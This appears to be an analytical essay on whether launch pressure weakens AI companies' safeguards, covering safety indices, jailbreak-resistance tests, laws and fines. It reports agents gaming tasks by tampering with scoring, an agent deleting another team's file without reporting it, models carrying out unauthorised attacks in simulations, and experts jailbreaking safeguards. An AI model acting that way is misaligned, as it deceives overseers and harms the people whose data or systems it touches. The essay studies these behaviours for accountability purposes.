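Safeguards can improve while the public becomes less safe. Suppose a company's old filter lets through 4% of dangerous requests and its new filter lets through 1%, but the new model is ten times as useful to an attacker. The expected harm would be two and a half times as large despite the better filter.

AI models' abilities are growing fast. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, both models broke into it. The test did not measure how well those safeguards work, but it shows how much now depends on them.

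### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compares nine companies, most recently in July 2026. The institute's staff collected public documents and companies' survey answers, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points.

| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Current harms | Information sharing |
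|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | D− |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. OpenAI's drop may be tiny, because its score is 0.02 points below the cutoff for a C+. xAI's drop is larger, since a D requires at least 1 point. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

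Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, although Meta is the only one of the three that has published a safety framework. A company with good documents doesn't necessarily have better-behaved models. The reviewers also noticed that several American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, while weakening their promises to pause.

These grades are expert opinions, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Some reviewers are open critics of the industry, including David Krueger, who calls the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's page. The overall score also depends on matters such as military work and whistleblower protection, which have little to do with releasing a model too early. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*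 (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

### Promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the promises those companies had made to the US government since 2023. They turned eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

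OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. xAI hadn't signed the promises, so it got no score. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to fit its own scores for individual companies.)

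OpenAI ranked first for the year in which it reportedly squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Both can be true because the researchers checked whether a company had published evidence of testing, not how long the testing took. They also ignored press reports and leaks, and gave credit for good practices even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although its own child-safety staff were objecting to romantic chatbots that same year.

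The pattern of answers suggests that incentives affect what companies disclose. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, published enough to show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Others may have done the same without publishing evidence of it.

### How hard it is to defeat the safeguards

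AISI measures the strength of safeguards more directly. Its experts pose as attackers and time how long they need to find a general way of making a model answer requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says they succeeded against every system they tested, though the work had become much harder in some cases. They defeated one model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

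The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That may overstate the progress over time. AISI doesn't name the two models, and it also found very large differences between models released at about the same time, so part of the gap could be a difference between companies. AISI saw much less improvement outside biology and in open-weight models.

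More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them and on which of its models it chooses to protect. If so, weak safeguards are largely a company's choice, though the measurements can't show whether the company chose them to save time, save money or please users.

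The research organisation FAR.AI found a similar divide in a later comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat each one reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. xAI and Google could therefore have protected these models better with known methods, though doing so would have taken some money or time, or caused some wrongful refusals.

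Open-weight models differ just as much from one another. The testing company Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 such models, set up as agents in a sealed environment. The models complied in about 15% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

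On average, a model complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries. If each try had carried an independent 15% chance of compliance, the figure would have been 56%. The models evidently fail repeatedly on the same requests, which should make the weaknesses easier for their developers to find. Arena hasn't yet tested closed models this way, so its results can't show whether those are safer.

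### Changes after launch

A model's test score at launch can go out of date within weeks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 biology requests that the group now repeats regularly. A model should refuse the hazardous requests for general users and answer the harmless and borderline ones.

| Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
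| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous requests refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous requests refused | 88.5% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless or borderline requests answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

Within a week, Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the ideal change: it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests with almost no loss of protection, still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. This fits Anthropic's statement a few days later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, that it had continued to reduce wrongful blocks by its filters. Google's change looks like a new or stricter filter, because the refusals began to come from outside the model. Grok 4.7 became less strict between early October and early November 2026, and answered slightly more of the harmless requests in return. SecureBio doesn't explain why Google and xAI made their changes.

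Together, these measurements suggest that the best safeguards against the most serious misuse have become considerably stronger since 2024. OpenAI's own tests of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks support the same conclusion. But the improvement is uneven, and some companies have weakened their written promises over the same period.

### How often AI agents cheat

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 tests measures "reward hacking", which is when an agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan runs each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should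 respect. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
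| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). According to the report, the seven best-scoring models were all made by OpenAI and Anthropic.

The test measures how a model behaves when users want ordinary work done. It does not measure misuse filters, and an agent with a perfect filter against questions about weapons could still cheat. Gray Swan scores protection against misuse separately. In those tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon.

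A high rate of cheating also doesn't prove that a company removed a safeguard. Developers reward models for reaching a goal during training, and a model can learn to cheat because cheating earned the reward. The company's fault may then be that it didn't correct the habit before launch. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over similar problems, and a company in a greater hurry might have released it.

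Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, although both models come from the same laboratory under the same leadership. The gap between them, 54.8 percentage points, is wider than the gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Commentators often attribute such results to company culture, saying that one company cares about safety and another doesn't, but that doesn't easily explain such a large difference within one company.

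Some difference between the two models must therefore matter a great deal. Neon belongs to a newer generation, and Google's Flash models are its faster, cheaper line, so the company may have improved its training or put less work into the cheaper product. Company culture could still affect the average score, as the success of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. But one Grok model's score is poor evidence about all the people who work on Grok, just as Gemini 3.8 Flash's score would be misleading about Neon.

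OpenAI's models did better than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's test but worse in hacking exercises whose results AISI published in July 2026. Each of the five models did 475 exercises, and all five sometimes broke the rules. OpenAI's three models did so in 11.4% to 14.1% of exercises and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary. The models in Gray Swan's table are newer and the tasks are different, so OpenAI may have improved, or its models may behave better outside hacking exercises. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

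Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known shortcuts into the tasks, so that software can detect when a model takes one. Errors by judges could easily change the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller relative GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 0.8% and 1.1% in Gray Swan's testing, but they are very unlikely to explain the difference between 8% and 63%.

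### A study that would test the charge

None of these comparisons connects the strength of a company's safeguards to what its rivals were doing at the time. A study that did so would have to include every major launch, whether or not it caused trouble, and record the following:

| Item | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Release date | The actual date, and the date in the company's plans three months earlier |
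| Rivals' launches | Comparable models released in the previous two weeks, and launches the managers were expecting |
| Days of testing | Separate counts for early versions and for the version released |
| Safeguard scores at launch | The same harmful and harmless requests, sent to the public product on its first day |
| Rules tightened soon after | The same test again after 30 and 90 days |

Even the length of testing needs a careful definition. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release but received the updated launch candidates only 11 days before, so the test could be counted as either 22 or 11 days long.

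If launch pressure weakens safeguards, launches that closely follow a rival's should have shorter safety tests and lower safety scores than the same company's other launches. The comparison has to be within each company because pooling companies can produce a gap that pressure didn't cause. Suppose a careful company always refuses 98% of harmful requests and makes two of its ten launches under pressure. A careless company always refuses 80% and makes eight of its ten under pressure. Across both companies, the average refusal rate is 83.6% for launches under pressure and 94.4% for the rest, even though pressure changed nothing at either company.

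Researchers could allow for this with the regression S = C + bR + dA + T. Here S is a model's safeguard score at launch, C is the company's usual level, R is 1 if a rival has just launched and 0 otherwise, A is the model's ability, and T is the trend across the industry. A clearly negative b would support the charge. The first regression should not adjust for the number of days spent testing, because pressure may lower the score by shortening testing, and adjusting for it would hide that effect.

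The score has to cover wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that balances the two, and researchers could use a similar one if they ran it on the day of each launch.

If a company weakened safeguards for publicity, it would loosen the rules people notice, such as those on pictures of celebrities, and leave its obscure rules alone, whether or not a rival had just released a model. It would tighten the visible rules only once the coverage began to hurt the company. Researchers would need separate scores for different kinds of request to detect this pattern.

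A company may have good reasons to tighten a rule after a launch, so tightening is stronger evidence of a rushed release if the model also scored lower at launch than the company's previous model.

### Missing data and other explanations

Outsiders know when models were released but almost never when companies had planned to release them, so they usually can't tell whether a company brought a launch forward because a rival announced a model. They also lack full counts of testing days, and scattered complaints from outside testers about shrinking access are no substitute. Companies rarely disclose the launches they cancelled, and a comparison that omits those would make hurried and patient companies look more alike than they are.

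Researchers can't recover most old safeguard scores. A company can change its filters without changing the model's name, as Google apparently did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so testing an old model today doesn't show how it behaved at release. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone who kept the original file can test it again.

Other factors could create a false link between rivals' launches and weak safeguards. Companies may release models in the same month because new chips arrived or a conference was due. A cheap model may get both a quick test and a light filter because managers consider it harmless. A real link could also be hidden, because a company with excellent early test results has good reason to finish testing quickly, which would make short tests look safer than they are.

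Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying unexpected launches. If a rival releases a model without warning after a company has set its own launch date, the company's test results can't have caused the rival's release. Researchers could then check whether the company moved its date or cut its remaining tests, and compare it with companies that had no launch planned.

There may be too few launches for a firm answer. If researchers found 20 launches under pressure and 20 without it, and scores typically varied by 10 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the study would reliably detect only effects of about nine points or more. A smaller effect could still matter a great deal for questions about biological weapons. The best models refuse almost all of these, and a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 97% would triple the number of dangerous answers.

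Companies could supply much of the missing information without revealing how their filters work. For each launch, researchers would mainly need the planned date, the dates testers received each version, and the dates of any later changes to the safeguards.

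## What does a company risk by releasing with weak safeguards, and do laws change the calculation?

A company that cuts its tests short saves time immediately, but it suffers a loss only if something goes wrong and someone holds it responsible. In the worked example with two rival companies, skipping the tests was profitable unless an accident would cost the company more than 375, nearly four times the value of the whole market. The penalties AI companies have faced are tiny by comparison, although fines are only part of what a company can lose.

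### The costs a company bears

Fines are the easiest cost to measure. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million (about $137 million), the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The fine was for misleading blue checkmarks and had nothing to do with Grok (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A few weeks later X released the feature that people used to digitally undress strangers, so the fine evidently didn't make the company cautious about other risks.

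Damages could cost more. By August 2026 SpaceX had set aside $354 million for lawsuits it thought it would probably lose, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That sum covers the whole company, and Grok's share is unknown. Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI, as in *Raine v. OpenAI*, but the courts have not settled whether the law makes it liable.

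Emergency repairs use staff time and computing power, and outsiders can't easily estimate what these cost. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

The number of business customers a company loses through weak safeguards is harder to estimate. xAI spent months trying to persuade businesses to use Grok for programming, with limited success. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that even some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok, because rival tools worked better. Businesses that avoid Grok may therefore be worried about scandal or may just want a better coding tool.

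It is also hard to tell whether weak safeguards cause staff to leave. A shareholder group complained that SpaceX's filing for its share sale left out an "exodus" of xAI's co-founders after the takeover in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Founders often leave after a takeover, so blaming weak safeguards would require knowing why each co-founder left.

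### The legal aftermath of Grok's images

The flood of sexualised images in January 2026 is the best test of what weak safeguards cost, because so many authorities acted at once.

| Who acted | First step | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Restored it within about three weeks |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X on January 12 | Narrowed the case on October 14, with no findings yet |
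| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X on January 26 | No decision by December 3 |
| California's attorney general | Demanded in January that xAI stop the images | Still investigating in April |
| French prosecutors | Summoned Musk to answer questions in April | He didn't appear |
| Oregon and Virginia | Sued in November | Cases only just begun |

Private plaintiffs sued too. In January, Ashley St. Clair accused xAI of choosing to "willfully turn a blind eye" to sexual exploitation, as quoted in Law360's *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger* (2026).

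The Commission's case is the most relevant to hurried launches. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and before they add a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle, who has studied how X and Grok are connected, argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to add a chatbot without assessing it first.

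Vergnolle also writes that Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". X's risk reports can't establish that motive, because they show what the company failed to assess but not why. French prosecutors are looking into the motive and suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. If they prove it, that would be the first evidence that the scandal was planned, but so far it is only a suspicion. The summons that Musk ignored concerned several allegations, including complicity in distributing child abuse images, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

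Ofcom has a narrower case because British law gives it limited powers over illegal images created by a standalone chatbot, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). It is therefore investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on its network, and is not investigating xAI, which built the model. In October it set aside its questions about children's access to pornography after X corrected a fault in its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator has yet to decide whether it has grounds for a provisional finding against X, which the company could contest.

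Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in Britain, but only while the company is still breaking the law. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggested removing this condition (Griffiths, 2026). Under the current rules, a company that releases a feature without proper safeguards and fixes it a few weeks later can probably avoid being blocked, though Ofcom can still fine it. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines under the Act, worth more than £7 million, but had received only £135,000. Most of those fines went to small foreign sites. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay because they usually have British assets that a court could seize.

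### How the sums compare with SpaceX's income

SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion and a profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla*. Against those figures, even the largest fine the Commission could impose over Grok looks manageable:

| Sum | Amount | Equivalent for SpaceX in that quarter |
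|---|---|---|
| EU fine over checkmarks | $137 million | Less than one day's revenue |
| Money set aside for lawsuits | $354 million | About a week's profit |
| Highest possible EU fine over Grok | About $1.1 billion | About 23 days' profit |

The last figure is the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act, 6% of worldwide annual turnover, calculated from SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. It is less than 0.1% of SpaceX's valuation of about $1.7 trillion.

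It assumes the Commission would count all of SpaceX's revenue. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the unit containing X and xAI had revenue of only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, 6% of the unit's yearly revenue would be just under $200 million. SpaceX's purchase of xAI may therefore have made the possible fine more than five times as large, while giving xAI an owner that could easily pay it.

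The managers responsible for Grok might notice a fine more than shareholders would. SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, according to 中财网's *SpaceX遭两州起诉 AI业务1.7万亿估值面临考验* (2026), a Chinese financial report. A fine of $1.1 billion would equal more than half a year of profit at that rate. SpaceX as a whole lost $4.9 billion in 2025, so a profitable quarter may overstate its ability to absorb a fine in a bad year.

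Losing access to a market could cost much more than a fine, and SpaceX warned investors that the investigations might lead to this. Investors still bought $75 billion of its shares in June, but SpaceX also has a rocket business and a satellite internet service, so we can't tell from the sale how much they thought Grok's legal troubles would cost.

Slow enforcement further weakens the threat of a fine. The European Commission spent two years investigating X's checkmarks before it fined the company. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings about scam advertisements only in December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AI companies replace their best models every few months. By the time a fine arrives, the company may have withdrawn the model, and the managers who rushed its release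 may have left.

Politics may also reduce the fines a company expects to pay. In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support X's attempt to have the checkmark fine annulled. But the fine had some effect while X was contesting it. In July the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

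### Punishing the accident or the skipped test

A law can impose a fine after an accident, or for skipping the tests whether or not anything goes wrong. The second kind of fine can be much smaller and still deter the company. In the worked example, if an accident costs the company 200, skipping the tests adds 30 to its expected winnings and 16 to its expected accident costs, so it gains 14 on average.

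A fine charged after an accident would have to be at least 175 to remove the gain from skipping the tests, because skipping them makes an accident only eight percentage points more likely. A fine for skipping the tests would need to be only 14 if the regulator always found out, or 28 if it found out half the time.

A regulator can see an accident, but it can impose the smaller fine for poor testing only if it knows what the company did and has a standard to judge it by. If the standard is crude, companies will meet it with little effort. For instance, a two-day test and a two-month test would both satisfy a rule that required "testing for biological risks".

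### What the rules require before a launch

SpaceX named the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as risks to xAI when it prepared to sell shares, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). All three laws put duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
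| EU AI Act | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce serious risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

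The laws leave the most disputed decisions to the companies. Developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, and none of the three laws sets a minimum testing period or a minimum number of dangerous requests that a filter must block. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final RAISE Act dropped that ban.

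Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own safety framework. If the framework promises an outside audit before release and the company launches without one, California's attorney general can sue. But the company can avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one, so the law may discourage the firm promises that would restrain a hurried launch.

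The fines in California and New York are too small to deter a large developer by themselves. SpaceX's AI division took in $1 million roughly every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws mostly create a record of what companies do, which has some value because a false report could help plaintiffs in a later lawsuit. SB 53 also protects staff who report dangers.

The EU's law has more force. A fine of 3% of turnover would have cost SpaceX about $560 million in 2025, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission has had these powers over general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, so companies have had little chance to learn how strictly it will use them.

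In early December the EU also began to enforce a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban is much more specific than a duty to assess risks, and a company can't satisfy it by writing a report. Vergnolle nevertheless questions whether new rules are the best approach when the EU could vigorously enforce the ones it already has. The Grok case supports this doubt, because the Digital Services Act already applied to X when the images spread, but 11 months later it hadn't led to a decision.

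### The models the US government held back

The American government acted much faster in June 2026, with hardly any written rules. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order that let the government check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, if the companies agreed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the government intervened in the release of three models while it was still working out the procedure.

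| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted organisations. |
| June 12 | The government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both for everyone. |
| June 26 | The government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. At its request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 approved customers. |
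| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. |

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software flaws, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research and agreed that it revealed no new danger. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts.

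Two months later, Anthropic let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. Either its other safeguards had improved enough to make this safe, or the original danger was smaller than the government had thought.

Whether or not the ban was justified, it showed how much a dispute over a safeguard can cost a company. Anthropic's new model became unavailable three days after launch and stayed that way for nearly three weeks. Nobody has published a figure for the lost sales, but no regulator in Europe or the United States had imposed anything as quick or as complete on Grok.

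A sudden ban deters carelessness only if companies know what to avoid. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic asked for a shared way of judging how serious a jailbreak is. If the government can ban a model over a minor flaw, a company may decide that extra testing won't prevent a ban.

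A predictable review would change the incentives more usefully. If examiners had 30 days to review every frontier model before release, they might find problems missed by a company that cut its own tests from four weeks to one. But the company could still release sooner by submitting the model earlier, so launch pressure might move to the weeks before the review.

The checks also focused mainly on hacking. The evaluation group METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. A review that tests only whether a model helps hackers could miss this kind of cheating.

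### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Gan, they promised four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. As of early December, it was too new to have much of a record.

The audits could still reduce the danger. Gan accepts that they may lead companies to put more effort into safety, and if an audit finds a missing filter before launch, engineers can add it. But if a rival announces a launch for Monday and the audit needs another two weeks, a company that goes ahead without waiting pays no fine under the accord and still gains customers.

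If a company tells customers that it follows certain safety controls and it doesn't, they or a state attorney general may be able to sue it for deception, even if the controls are voluntary. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October rely largely on claims of this kind about its products. The accord could therefore indirectly increase the legal risk of a rushed launch, provided that companies describe their controls precisely enough for a court to check whether they followed them.

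### Why agreeing to slow down is legally risky

Companies could reduce the pressure to launch by agreeing to wait for each other. Such an agreement would be legally risky in the United States, where antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement to delay new models might leave customers with older products at higher prices, much as a cartel does. Companies that lose a private antitrust suit may have to pay the plaintiffs three times their damages.

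Chatbot subscribers filed such a case on September 18, 2026, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

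The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because companies may independently reach the same view and say so in public. The defendants' behaviour doesn't look much like a cartel's, since Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other four days after the suit.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers can point to the risk of triple damages for agreeing on a delay, compared with a fine of $1 million for breaking a safety law. Companies take much less legal risk when they share a method for testing jailbreaks or warn each other of a new attack, because this doesn't reduce what customers can buy, whereas agreeing on launch dates might. A government rule that applied the same waiting period to every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

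Another possibility is to make being first less valuable. In Gan's model, companies slow down as much as they would under a common rule if each publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, because none can then get ahead. Gan warns that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

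In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar but more limited arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

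Such evaluators could learn the planned launch dates and testing times, which outsiders usually don't know, and whether managers overruled a warning. Their presence may also make managers more careful, since an order to shorten a test could appear in a published report.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, METR can't stop a launch or impose a fine. Like other outside testers, it also needs the company's consent for access. The arrangement therefore mostly documents a rushed launch. It would also make a rushed launch riskier for the company if regulators could use the evaluators' records to prove that the company had broken its own framework, or if the law required companies to keep evaluators on site and barred them from launching until those evaluators had finished.
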